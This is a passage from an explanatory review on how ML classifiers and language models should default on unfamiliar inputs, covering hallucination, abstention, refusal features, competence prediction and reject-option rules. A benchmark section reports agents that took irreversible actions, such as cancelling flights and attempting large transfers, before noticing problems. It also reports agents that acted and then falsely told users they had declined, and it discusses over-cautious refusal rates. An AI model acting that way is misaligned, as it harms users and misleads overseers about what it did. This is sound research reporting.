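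Developers build language models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from a very large collection and picks up most of its factual knowledge. In fine-tuning, it learns how to respond to users from a much smaller set of examples. How it responds by default to unfamiliar questions depends heavily on fine-tuning.

### What the unfamiliar training examples teach

Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a language model on doctors' questions about drug doses, each with the correct answer. Some questions are about drugs that hardly appeared in the pretraining text. The model hasn't learned the doses of those drugs, but it can still lower its training loss by learning the typical form of an answer, such as a round number of milligrams. When a doctor later asks about another drug the model has learned nothing about, it answers with a round number of milligrams.

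Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They hypothesised that a fine-tuned model's responses move towards a "blind guess" as questions become less familiar. This is the single response that gives the lowest loss over all the unfamiliar training examples, and they call it blind because it doesn't depend on the question.

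They used Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA. They first ran the pretrained model on the questions to find out which were unfamiliar. A question counted as unfamiliar if the model got more than 6 of 12 sampled answers wrong on TriviaQA, or gave the correct letter a probability below about 70 percent on MMLU. They then varied the labels or rewards and kept the rest of the training the same.

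| Training | Labels or rewards | Response as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, MMLU | unfamiliar examples spread evenly over A, B, C and D | approached 25% for each letter |
| Supervised, MMLU | unfamiliar examples half B and half C | approached 50% for B and 50% for C |
| Supervised, TriviaQA | true answers for every example | more wrong answers |
| Supervised, TriviaQA | "I don't know" for unfamiliar examples | more "I don't know" |
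| Reinforcement learning, both sets | +2 if right, −3 if wrong, −3 for abstaining | more random guesses |
| Reinforcement learning, both sets | +2 if right, −3 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | more abstentions |

Another TriviaQA model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were spread over familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. How often it wrote "I don't know" did not depend on how familiar a question was. The labels therefore have to be on questions the model cannot answer, since teaching it to abstain often is not enough.

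In the reinforcement learning experiments, the model tried out responses and received rewards for them. The average reward for a random guess among four letters is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75. This is better than abstaining if the reward for abstaining is −3, and worse if it is 0.

The image networks described earlier also drifted towards a constant, which reflected their whole training set. In a pretrained language model, according to Kang and colleagues, the constant reflects only the unfamiliar part of the fine-tuning data. If the clinic built its competence estimator from a pretrained language model, the estimator might therefore default to the system's accuracy on unfamiliar training examples, say 30 percent, instead of the system's overall accuracy of 92 percent.

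An experiment with reward models supports this. A reward model predicts how good a response to a question is. Here it predicted only whether the answer was right, so it was a competence estimator. Half of the familiar training examples had right answers. Predictions for unfamiliar test questions moved towards 1 when all the unfamiliar training examples had right answers, and towards 0, the minimum-competence default, when they all had wrong answers.

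Those labels were deliberately one-sided, but true labels can have a similar effect. Kang and colleagues trained models to write short biographies and summaries of book and film plots, with a reward of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. A reward model had to estimate these rewards, because checking every text during training would have been too slow. They compared two versions:

- The standard reward model learned from texts by GPT-3.5. Some of these contained true facts that Llama 2 had no way to verify, so the reward model learned to give high rewards to unfamiliar claims and later overrated inventions.
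- The "conservative" reward model learned from texts by Llama 2 itself. Topics that were unfamiliar to the reward model were also unfamiliar to the writer, so the claims about them were mostly false and had low rewards.

The table gives the average share of true facts in the texts that each writing model produced.

| Training of the writing model | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 47% | 45% |
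| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The models trained with the conservative reward model included about as many true facts as those trained with the standard one, but far fewer false ones. For example, when asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog and his owner Jimmy. The conservatively trained model wrote only that the show was a series of short films with puppets, which is vague but mostly right.

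These results come from one small model, and the test questions were unfamiliar only in content, since they had the same form as the fine-tuning questions. Kang and colleagues point out that a model may write nonsense when the type of request is also new, but they did not study that case. They also say that many real questions are partly familiar, and their account doesn't explain what happens with those.

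### A default that a familiar name switches off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a default inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a replacement model that approximates Haiku's internal computations with "features", units that often correspond to a concept a person can name. They traced which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt, then tested the result by changing the same features in Haiku.

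One prompt concerned Michael Batkin, a name Haiku does not recognise. When the model simply had to continue a sentence about the sport he plays, it wrote "pickleball". When a user asked for the sport, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him. The apology came about as follows:

1. The format of a conversation with a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
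2. An unfamiliar name activates these features further.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
4. For Batkin nothing suppresses them, so they outweigh the features that favour naming a sport.

When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a sport seemingly at random, in one case chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, it sometimes responded with words like "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

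This is close to a minimum-competence default, since the model declines unless something indicates that it can answer. However, a familiar name can be enough to make it answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the model recognised his name. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about a less well-known researcher, it declined without any intervention. Recognition works like a novelty score here and has the same limitation, because the model may be unable to answer a question about a familiar person.

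The explanation is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and only very strong interventions had interesting effects. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Refusals of harmful requests involve different features from refusals due to a lack of knowledge. Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because the mixture produces a toxic gas. Features for particular dangers activate more general "harmful request" features, which lead to the refusal. The model may be able to write the advertisement, so its refusal is not evidence of low competence. A study that counts both types of refusal together does not measure how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge.

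#### Steering a model between refusal and invention

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that they could switch on and off "knowledge refusals", in which a model gives a lack of information as its reason for refusing. They asked open models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched the models' internal activity for directions that were active almost only for known or almost only for unknown entities. The "unknown" direction also responded to misspelled and altered names, such as "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*.

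Steering means adding one of these directions to the model's activity while it processes a question. With the "unknown" direction added, Gemma 2 2B refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about where the basketball star LeBron James was born. With the "known" direction added, it invented a birth date for a made-up player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously refused to describe. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.

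The effect was less balanced than these examples suggest, because adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly on average. The effects were also weaker in two larger models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. The added directions were about twice as large as the model's normal activity at that point, so the experiments are better evidence of what can cause a refusal than of what usually causes one.

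Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the pretrained model, but the same directions also controlled refusals in the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning therefore seems to connect an existing signal of familiarity to a new response. This would help explain why, in Kang and colleagues' experiments, labeling unfamiliar training questions "I don't know" also led the model to abstain on new unfamiliar questions of the same form.

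#### When the signal to abstain comes too late

Other models seem to start from the opposite default. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and questions that require several documents, one of which was missing. Just before the model wrote its first word, they compared its score for the most likely opening of an answer with its score for the most likely opening of an abstention. The model went on to give the type of response with the higher score 97.6 percent of the time.

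On average, the models leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11 percent for a Qwen model to 41 percent for a Gemma model. Some components in the earlier layers increasingly favored answering. Later components favored abstention but were often too weak to reverse the outcome. Amplifying these later components barely reduced the unsupported answers, even at a thousand times their normal strength.

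This is hard to reconcile with a "can't answer" response that is on by default, as in Haiku, but the models, methods and questions differ. If a passage about a familiar topic leaves out the fact needed to answer a question, the question itself contains nothing unfamiliar, so a mechanism that relies on recognising names would favour answering, as it did for Karpathy.

The models' internal activity did contain useful information about whether a question was answerable. The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the components they had identified. Its decisions to answer or abstain were right 12 percentage points more often than the models' own, and it abstained 2.5 times less often on answerable questions. It also helped on question sets it had not been trained on.

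### How grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers keep producing models that guess because of the tests they use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess might earn a point and "I don't know" can't, so abstaining is never the best strategy. Of ten widely used tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth might give partial credit, but possibly less than it gives to a fair response that contains a hallucination.

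Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors start in pretraining. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can reliably get them right only if they appeared in its training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Their proof applies to models whose probabilities match the text they were trained on, which pretraining encourages. A model that always abstained when unsure would make no such errors, so fine-tuning could in principle remove them. But developers have little reason to fine-tune a model this way if it then does worse on the main tests.

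Kalai and colleagues suggest that test questions should state a confidence target t. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this target, which does not match its own formula.)

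Suppose a clinic tests a language model on 100 questions about drug doses, 60 about common drugs and 40 about rare ones. The model has a 90 percent chance of being right on each question about a common drug and a 30 percent chance on each question about a rare one. If it answers everything, it will get 66 right and 34 wrong on average. If it answers only the questions about common drugs, it will get 54 right and 6 wrong on average.

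| Grading | Answers all 100 questions | Answers only the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for wrong answers | 66 | 54 |
| 75% confidence target | 66 − 3 × 34 = −36 | 54 − 3 × 6 = 36 |

Under the usual grading, the model that guesses scores 12 points higher than the model that abstains on rare drugs, but with the confidence target it scores 72 points lower.

Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not train models under the two kinds of grading. The reinforcement learning experiments with Llama 2 come close to doing so. In one setup, the model received +2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. These rewards amount to a confidence target of 60 percent, because answering has a positive expected reward only above that level, and the model learned to abstain. When abstaining carried the same penalty as a wrong answer, the model learned to guess.

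A confidence target can only change the threshold for answering. If the model is 90 percent confident about rare drugs as well, it will answer all 100 questions and score −36, even though it follows the instructions exactly. The model may be overconfident like this on topics far from what it has learned, and the clinic would then need a better estimate of its competence, however the answers are graded.

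### Predicting whether a model will be right

The estimate could come from a separate model that has learned from records of right and wrong answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that a language model had no advantage in judging its own answers. They trained Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, an unrelated model, predicted Llama3-70B's correctness equally well after the same training, at 78.2 percent.

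If a model has no special access to its own competence, one predictor could serve many models. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a general predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the MMLU results of eight language models. It takes a question, a model's name and that model's response, and estimates the probability that the response is right. They tested it on two other models and, separately, on TriviaQA, a dataset not used in its training. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of right answers.

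| What was new | Predictor | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: Phi-3-mini | trained on Phi-3-mini | 0.853 | 0.026 |
| | general | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| The model: Qwen3-32B | trained on Qwen3-32B | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| | general | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| The dataset: TriviaQA | trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| | general | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| | general, recalibrated | 0.896 | 0.031 |

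With new models, the general predictor was about as good as predictors trained on those models. With the new dataset, it still ranked the answers well, but its probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on average. A threshold that gave a 5 percent error rate on MMLU could therefore give quite a different error rate on TriviaQA. Recalibrating the predictor on 5 percent of the TriviaQA data, about 700 labelled answers, fixed most of the problem. The clinic is in a similar position with its new scanner, except that it has no labelled images yet.

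Two further experiments suggest why predictors generalize more easily to new models than to new datasets. When the predictors were given only the question, the general one was 2 percentage points more accurate than those trained on a single model, so different language models tend to get the same questions wrong. When the predictors were also given the option the model had chosen, the general one's accuracy rose by 7 points and that of the single-model ones by 4. A predictor that can answer a question correctly can check any model's response against its own answer.

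Both advantages depend more on the questions than on the model. A new model faces the same kinds of questions, so most of what the predictor has learned still applies. A new dataset changes the topics, the difficulty and sometimes the format, as with MMLU, which gives four answer options, and TriviaQA, which gives none. The share of right answers at a given score can then change, even if answers with higher scores are still more likely to be right. TriviaQA is also a fairly mild test of transfer, since both datasets consist mainly of factual questions.

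Predicting whether a language model will answer correctly is harder without seeing its response. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) tested assessors that make this prediction before the model answers, which would let a system send a question the model is likely to get wrong elsewhere without running the model. It combined 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, giving 492 pairs. The assessors learned from results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and were tested on other MMLU-Pro questions and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks that served as the unseen domain.

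Even on MMLU-Pro, most assessors were close to chance, and the best had an AUC of about 0.7. Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured what share of questions each pair of language model and assessor could accept while keeping its error rate below 20, 10 or 5 percent. This share fell sharply at the stricter limits, and it was lower on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU-Pro. It depends on the language model's accuracy as well as on the assessor, so harder questions could account for part of the difference. But the best pairs on MMLU-Pro were not the best on BIG-Bench Hard, so a developer could not have chosen the right pair from familiar data. Lawal and colleagues found the same problem with engineering data.

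The gap between these assessors and the predictor built by Xiao and colleagues probably comes from the information each uses. A response contains a specific answer that another model can check, and it may also contain signs of doubt. The *PredictaBoard* assessors were simple classifiers given only a numerical representation of the question. Small language models that Pacchiardi and colleagues fine-tuned for the same task did no better.

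### How often models make each mistake

A language model can answer when it should abstain, or abstain when it could have answered. Counting abstentions doesn't distinguish these two errors. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8 percent of the entities correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.0 percent and abstained on about 31 percent, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7 percent and abstained on under 3 percent. Selective risk, the share of a model's answers that were wrong, was therefore 44 percent for Llama and 60 percent for Gemma.

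Llama's default looks clearly better, since it avoided many errors and gave just as many right answers, but the test cannot show how many of the entities it declined to describe it would have described correctly, if any. The same is unknown for GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined 56, 50 and 49 percent of the questions. *KGHaluBench* treats these rates as a sign of too much caution. They would be if the models knew many of the answers they declined to give, but a model that knew only half of all the answers would be right to decline the other half of the questions.

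To measure over-cautious refusals, a test needs questions that the model should be able to answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test with 50 items, some answerable from the evidence provided and some not. When told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave no unsupported answers, but they also abstained on 10 percent of the answerable items. The 10 percent is a rough figure because the test was tiny and both models are old by now.

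An abstention can also contain false information. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist and examined 64 of the responses that counted as abstentions. Of these, 23 added specific claims about related concepts, and in 11 of those 23 the claims were wrong or invented. A user who reads "I have no information about this, but it may be related to ..." could still form a false belief.

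#### Agents that should stop

The consequences can be worse for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments, such as travel bookings and bank accounts. In one version of each task, the agent has everything it needs. The other version differs in a single detail that should make the agent stop and either refuse or ask. For instance, the instructions may leave out necessary information, a tool may fail, or two records may contradict each other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing between them at random scores at most 25 percent.

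| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same overall score but made different mistakes. Gemini more often went ahead when it should have stopped, and Claude more often failed to carry out a task it should have completed. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on tasks that called for abstaining. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

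More capable agents were not always better at abstaining. From one generation to the next, Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining. Within a model, success on one version of a task was almost unrelated to success on the other version.

Most of the reasons to stop in this test have little to do with a lack of knowledge in the earlier sense, because the agent can usually discover the problem by reading the instructions or its tools' results. The users are also not trying to do harm, so training to refuse harmful requests helps little. The models were best at noticing that they lacked a suitable tool, getting both versions right in 67 percent of pairs. They were worst with conflicting evidence, at 28 percent.

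Liu and colleagues also looked at what the agents did on the tasks where they should have abstained:

- In 59.9 percent of the runs, the agent took no harmful step and clearly refused or asked for clarification.
- In 17.8 percent, it took no such step but did not tell the user that there was a problem.
- In 19.7 percent, it went ahead as if nothing were wrong.
- In 2.6 percent, it carried out the action and then told the user that it had declined.

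The last group is small, but it is the most dangerous, because the user has no reason to check. Agents also commonly acted first and noticed the problem afterwards. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Three models tried to transfer 5 million dollars, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them. In 74 percent of the failures where the problem came to light during the task, the agent had seen it in a tool's output before acting.

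The agents were also no more careful when a mistake would have been harder to undo. Half of the tasks asked for a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the other half asked only for a report. On the versions that called for abstention, the agents refused or asked in 63 percent of the runs that involved a change and 62 percent of the others. A sensible default should probably differ between the two kinds of task, because a wrong report can be corrected while a deleted file may be gone for good.

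## Which default has the lowest expected cost?

How cautious a default should be depends on how much harm a mistake and an abstention would each do. Once developers quantify both, they can use a simple rule to decide from any competence estimate whether the model should answer or abstain.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs W and an abstention costs A. If the system's competence on an input is p, answering costs (1 − p) × W on average. Answering is therefore cheaper than abstaining when (1 − p) × W < A, which rearranges to

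p > 1 − A / W

Chow published this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The threshold depends only on how bad a mistake is relative to an abstention. A clinic that considers a mistake ten times as bad should answer only when competence is above 90 percent. The same formula gives the thresholds for the reward schemes and confidence targets described earlier.

The table applies the rule to three of the candidate defaults, with the cost of an abstention fixed at 1.

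| Cost of a mistake | Threshold | Minimum (0) | Chance level (0.33) | Base rate (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0 | answer | answer | answer |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | abstain | answer | answer |
| 4 | 0.75 | abstain | abstain | answer |
| 10 | 0.90 | abstain | abstain | abstain |

The choice between two defaults changes the system's behaviour only if they fall on different sides of the threshold. When a mistake costs 10, zero and 0.85 are both below the threshold, so a radiologist sees every new-scanner image whichever default the clinic chooses. If the base rate were 0.92, using it as the default would mean that no radiologist saw those images. The first row shows that even a default of zero does not always lead to abstention. If abstaining does more harm than a mistake, the system should answer even when it is sure to be wrong.

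The rule assumes that p is correct. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested a fixed confidence threshold on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, using an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the model saw up to 18 frames of each video, it answered 64 percent of the questions and got 9.4 percent of those wrong. When it saw only six frames, its median confidence was still 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't detect when it lacks evidence. But the threshold worked better than the unchanged median suggests, because the model answered only 54 percent of the questions and its error rate stayed at about 9 percent.

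Deciding how bad a mistake is relative to an abstention can be harder than applying the rule, because a missed pneumonia and ten minutes of a radiologist's time have no common unit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares two methods that don't require developers to state this ratio. Developers can set a limit on selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. Franc and colleagues proved that the best strategy has the same form in both cases as under Chow's rule, which is to answer when the expected loss is below a threshold and abstain when it is above. A developer who sets either limit is therefore still choosing a ratio implicitly. If the limit leads the system to answer only when it is at least 90 percent likely to be correct, the system behaves as if a mistake were ten times as bad as an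 abstention.

### A thousand images from the new scanner

Suppose 1,000 images arrive from the new scanner and the classifier would label 800 of them correctly. Each abstention has a cost of 1. The clinic could answer all the images, abstain on all of them, or use a score to choose 500 to answer, on which the classifier is right 96 percent of the time.

| Policy | Mistakes | Abstentions | Total cost if a mistake costs 4 | Total cost if a mistake costs 10 |
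|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all | 200 | 0 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Abstain on all | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answer the 500 with the best scores | 20 | 500 | 580 | 700 |

Of the two blanket policies, answering has the lower expected cost if a mistake costs less than 5, and abstaining does if it costs more. Using the score has a lower expected cost than either policy in each column, and this holds whenever a mistake costs between about 2.8 and 25. Chow's rule explains these limits. The classifier is right on 480 of the 500 accepted images (96 percent) and 320 of the 500 rejected ones (64 percent), so answering only the accepted images has the lowest expected cost as long as the rule's threshold lies between those two percentages.

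If an estimator returns zero, or any other constant, for every unfamiliar image, all 1,000 get the same score and the clinic can't use the policy with the lowest expected cost. This is a reason to keep the original ranking among unfamiliar images even if the clinic doesn't trust the scores' absolute values.

The clinic doesn't know in advance that the classifier is right on 80 percent of the images, or 96 percent of the best ones, and accuracy on unseen domains varies too much for a safe guess. Guessing too high or too low can raise the total cost. If a mistake costs 10 and the clinic relies on a base rate of 0.92, it answers everything, and the total is 2,000 instead of 1,000. If a mistake costs 4 and the clinic assumes zero competence, the total is 1,000 instead of 800.

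### Rules that combine error and novelty

Some of the unfamiliar X-rays may show tumours, for which the classifier has no label. Its confidence can then be badly misleading. Suppose an X-ray has a 90 percent chance of showing a tumour, a 9.8 percent chance of showing pneumonia and a 0.2 percent chance of showing one of the other two conditions. A classifier trained without tumour X-rays divides all its probability among its three labels, so it gives pneumonia 9.8 / 10, or 98 percent. No confidence threshold can separate this X-ray from an ordinary case of pneumonia with the same score.

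Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule for a mixture of familiar and novel inputs. It has three costs: c_in for abstaining on a familiar input, c_out for answering a novel one, and the remainder, 1 − c_in − c_out, for a mistake on a familiar one. The system should abstain when

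(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − confidence) + c_out × g > c_in

Here "confidence" is the true probability of the most likely label for a familiar input, and g is a density ratio. It divides how common such inputs are among novel data by how common they are among familiar data. The term with the confidence measures the risk of an ordinary mistake, and the term with g measures novelty. With c_in fixed at 0.1, the rule changes as follows:

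| c_out | The system abstains when |
|---|---|
| 0 | confidence is below 89%, whatever g is |
| 0.1 | 0.8 × (1 − confidence) + 0.1 × g > 0.1 |
| 0.9 | g is above 0.11, whatever the confidence is |

The top row is Chow's rule, because answering a novel input carries no extra penalty. The bottom row is pure novelty rejection, because mistakes on familiar inputs carry no penalty. In the middle row, a system that is 96 percent confident about an X-ray abstains only if g exceeds 0.68, but one that is 90 percent confident abstains if g exceeds 0.2.

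In practice developers have to estimate both terms, so how well the rule works depends on how accurate the estimates are. Narasimhan and colleagues measured the average cost of the accepted inputs over all abstention rates, with CIFAR-100 photographs as the familiar data. Adding a novelty score to confidence reduced this cost from 0.318 to 0.204 when the novel images were house numbers, but raised it from 0.350 to 0.461 when they were textures.

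#### When the classifier can be right about novel inputs

The rule charges c_out for every novel input the system answers, right or wrong. That is appropriate for tumours, but not for the new scanner. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, give a version with more detailed costs, which makes it possible to work out what should change. The system abstains when

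W × (1 − confidence) + (N − A) × π / (1 − π) × g > A

where N is the cost of answering a novel input and π (pi) is the share of novel inputs. (Their version also allows the cost of abstaining to differ between familiar and novel inputs.)

If the classifier has the same probability q of being right on every novel image, then N is (1 − q) × W. Suppose a mistake costs 10 and an abstention costs 1. If q is zero, N is 10 and the factor N − A is 9. If q is 80 percent, N is 2 and the factor is 1, so assuming that the classifier gets all of the new scanner's images wrong would give novelty nine times too much weight. If q is still 80 percent but a mistake costs only 4, N is 0.8 and the factor is negative, so novelty is no longer a reason to abstain. Franc and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that answering a novel input costs more than abstaining on it. That assumption fails exactly when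 q is above Chow's threshold.

#### A rule that does not need the share of novel inputs

The factor π / (1 − π) is a problem because clinics rarely know it and it can change from week to week. It is about 0.05 if 5 percent of the X-rays come from the new scanner, and 1 if half of them do. The same image from the new scanner can therefore go from accepted to rejected because of where other patients had their X-rays taken.

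Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, avoid this by fixing the share of familiar inputs that the system must accept, t. Subject to that, they minimise a weighted sum of two quantities: the selective risk on familiar inputs, with weight 1 − α, and the share of novel inputs that the system accepts, with weight α. The best score is then

expected loss on a familiar input + α × t / (1 − α) × g

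and the system abstains when the score is above a threshold. With t at 95 percent and α at 0.5, the factor on g is 0.95. The clinic can set the threshold on old-scanner images alone, by choosing the value that lets 95 percent of them through. Neither number depends on how many images come from the new scanner.

The radiologists' workload still depends on π. Suppose the rule accepts 95 percent of old-scanner images and 20 percent of new-scanner images. Out of 1,000 X-rays, the radiologists get about 88 if 5 percent come from the new scanner and 425 if half do. A limit on total abstentions would keep the workload steady, but the best rule would then depend on π again.

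Developers also need g. Franc and colleagues proved that no method can reliably learn the best rule from familiar data alone unless it makes assumptions about the novel data. Their method learns g from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and novel inputs, such as everything the system receives in a month of use. They tested it with ImageNet as the familiar data and five sets of images from new classes as the novel data. The combined cost, averaged over the share of familiar images accepted, was between 4 and 7 percent, compared with 9 to 17 percent for confidence alone and 13 to 17 percent for the estimated g alone.

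The clinic could learn g from both scanners' unlabelled images, but the rule would then penalize new-scanner images that the classifier labels correctly, as Choi and colleagues' training does.

### The case for zero and the case against it

The best argument for defaulting to the minimum is that answering wrongly can do more harm than abstaining unnecessarily. Suppose a mistake carries a loss of 10 and an abstention a loss of 1. Abstaining when the system would have been right then adds an avoidable loss of 1, while answering when it is sure to be wrong adds 9. Someone who knows nothing about the system's accuracy on the new scanner has good reason to avoid the larger loss.

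Expected cost may also be the wrong measure when mistakes are irreversible, because it assumes that enough small gains can make up for a large loss. A clinic that saves radiologists' time on thousands of X-rays cannot use that time to reverse a patient's death. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about medicine, where one catastrophic decision may outweigh many good ones.

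These arguments support abstaining, but they do not show that the system's competence is zero. Rajendran and LeVine's zero is only a lower bound, and it can be far off as a forecast. If the classifier is right on 80 percent of the new scanner's images, an estimate of 0 has an average squared error of 0.80, compared with 0.16 for an estimate of 0.8. An estimate of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 whatever the accuracy is.

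Reporting zero also imposes the same decision on people whose costs are different. At night, with no radiologist in the building, the cost of an abstention might rise from 1 to 3. If a mistake still costs 10, Chow's threshold falls from 90 to 70 percent. Abstaining on all 1,000 images would then cost 3,000, while answering them all would cost 2,000. An estimator that reports zero would still lead the night staff to abstain, because the zero is based on daytime costs and omits the information they need to decide for themselves.

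#### "Probably wrong" and "no evidence"

A zero can mean that the system is sure to be wrong, as with the tumour, or that nobody knows whether it will be right, as with the scanner. Fixing the first problem requires a new label, while fixing the second requires a few hundred labelled images.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, separate the two by asking how much better the system could do if it had unlimited data. They call the expected difference regret. Suppose a classifier has to choose between "normal" and "pneumonia" for two X-rays, and two models fit its training data equally well:

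| | Model 1: pneumonia | Model 2: pneumonia | Average | Accuracy with full knowledge | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint shadow, old scanner | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Clear image, new scanner | 95% | 25% | 60% | 85% | 25 points |

The classifier answers "pneumonia" for both X-rays, with an estimated 60 percent chance of being right each time. More data would not help with the faint shadow. For the new scanner, more data would show which model is right, and the classifier would then answer either "pneumonia" with an estimated 95 percent chance of being right or "normal" with an estimated 75 percent chance. Chow's rule treats the two X-rays alike. A rule that abstains when regret exceeds 10 points would answer for the faint shadow and abstain for the new scanner.

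That would be a poor rule for deciding what to do with the clinic's patients, because answering the first X-ray has an expected cost of 4 when a mistake costs 10, while sending it to a radiologist costs 1. Regret is more useful for deciding which images to have labelled. Franc and Paplham have tested their rule only on simulated data, where it had the lowest regret of the methods they compared. With small training sets it performed almost the same as a rule based on total uncertainty, because nearly all the uncertainty then came from the lack of data.

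### Intervals and worst-case rules

An interval can express a lack of evidence without implying that the system will fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the balance of evidence, which is how strongly the evidence favours one conclusion, from its weight, which is how much evidence there is. A single probability mainly conveys the balance.

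In a well-known example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also on "blue or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. An interval of 0 to 2/3 for the probability of blue can accommodate both. This interpretation is controversial, because people may suspect that whoever offers a bet with unknown odds has an advantage. Still, the proportion of red marbles is known and the proportion of blue is not, and a familiar image that scores 0.5 differs from an unfamiliar one with the same score in the same way.

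An interval doesn't settle what to do, though. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) points out that options with interval-valued benefits have no unique ranking, and recommends choosing a decision rule before seeing the results. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several such rules. Suppose the clinic puts the classifier's competence on a new-scanner image between 0.6 and 0.95:

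| Rule | What it minimises or requires | Mistake costs 4 | Mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case (Γ-maximin) | the highest possible expected cost | abstain | abstain |
| Minimax regret | the largest possible loss compared with the better option | answer | abstain |
| Maximality | one option must be better across the whole interval | undecided | undecided |

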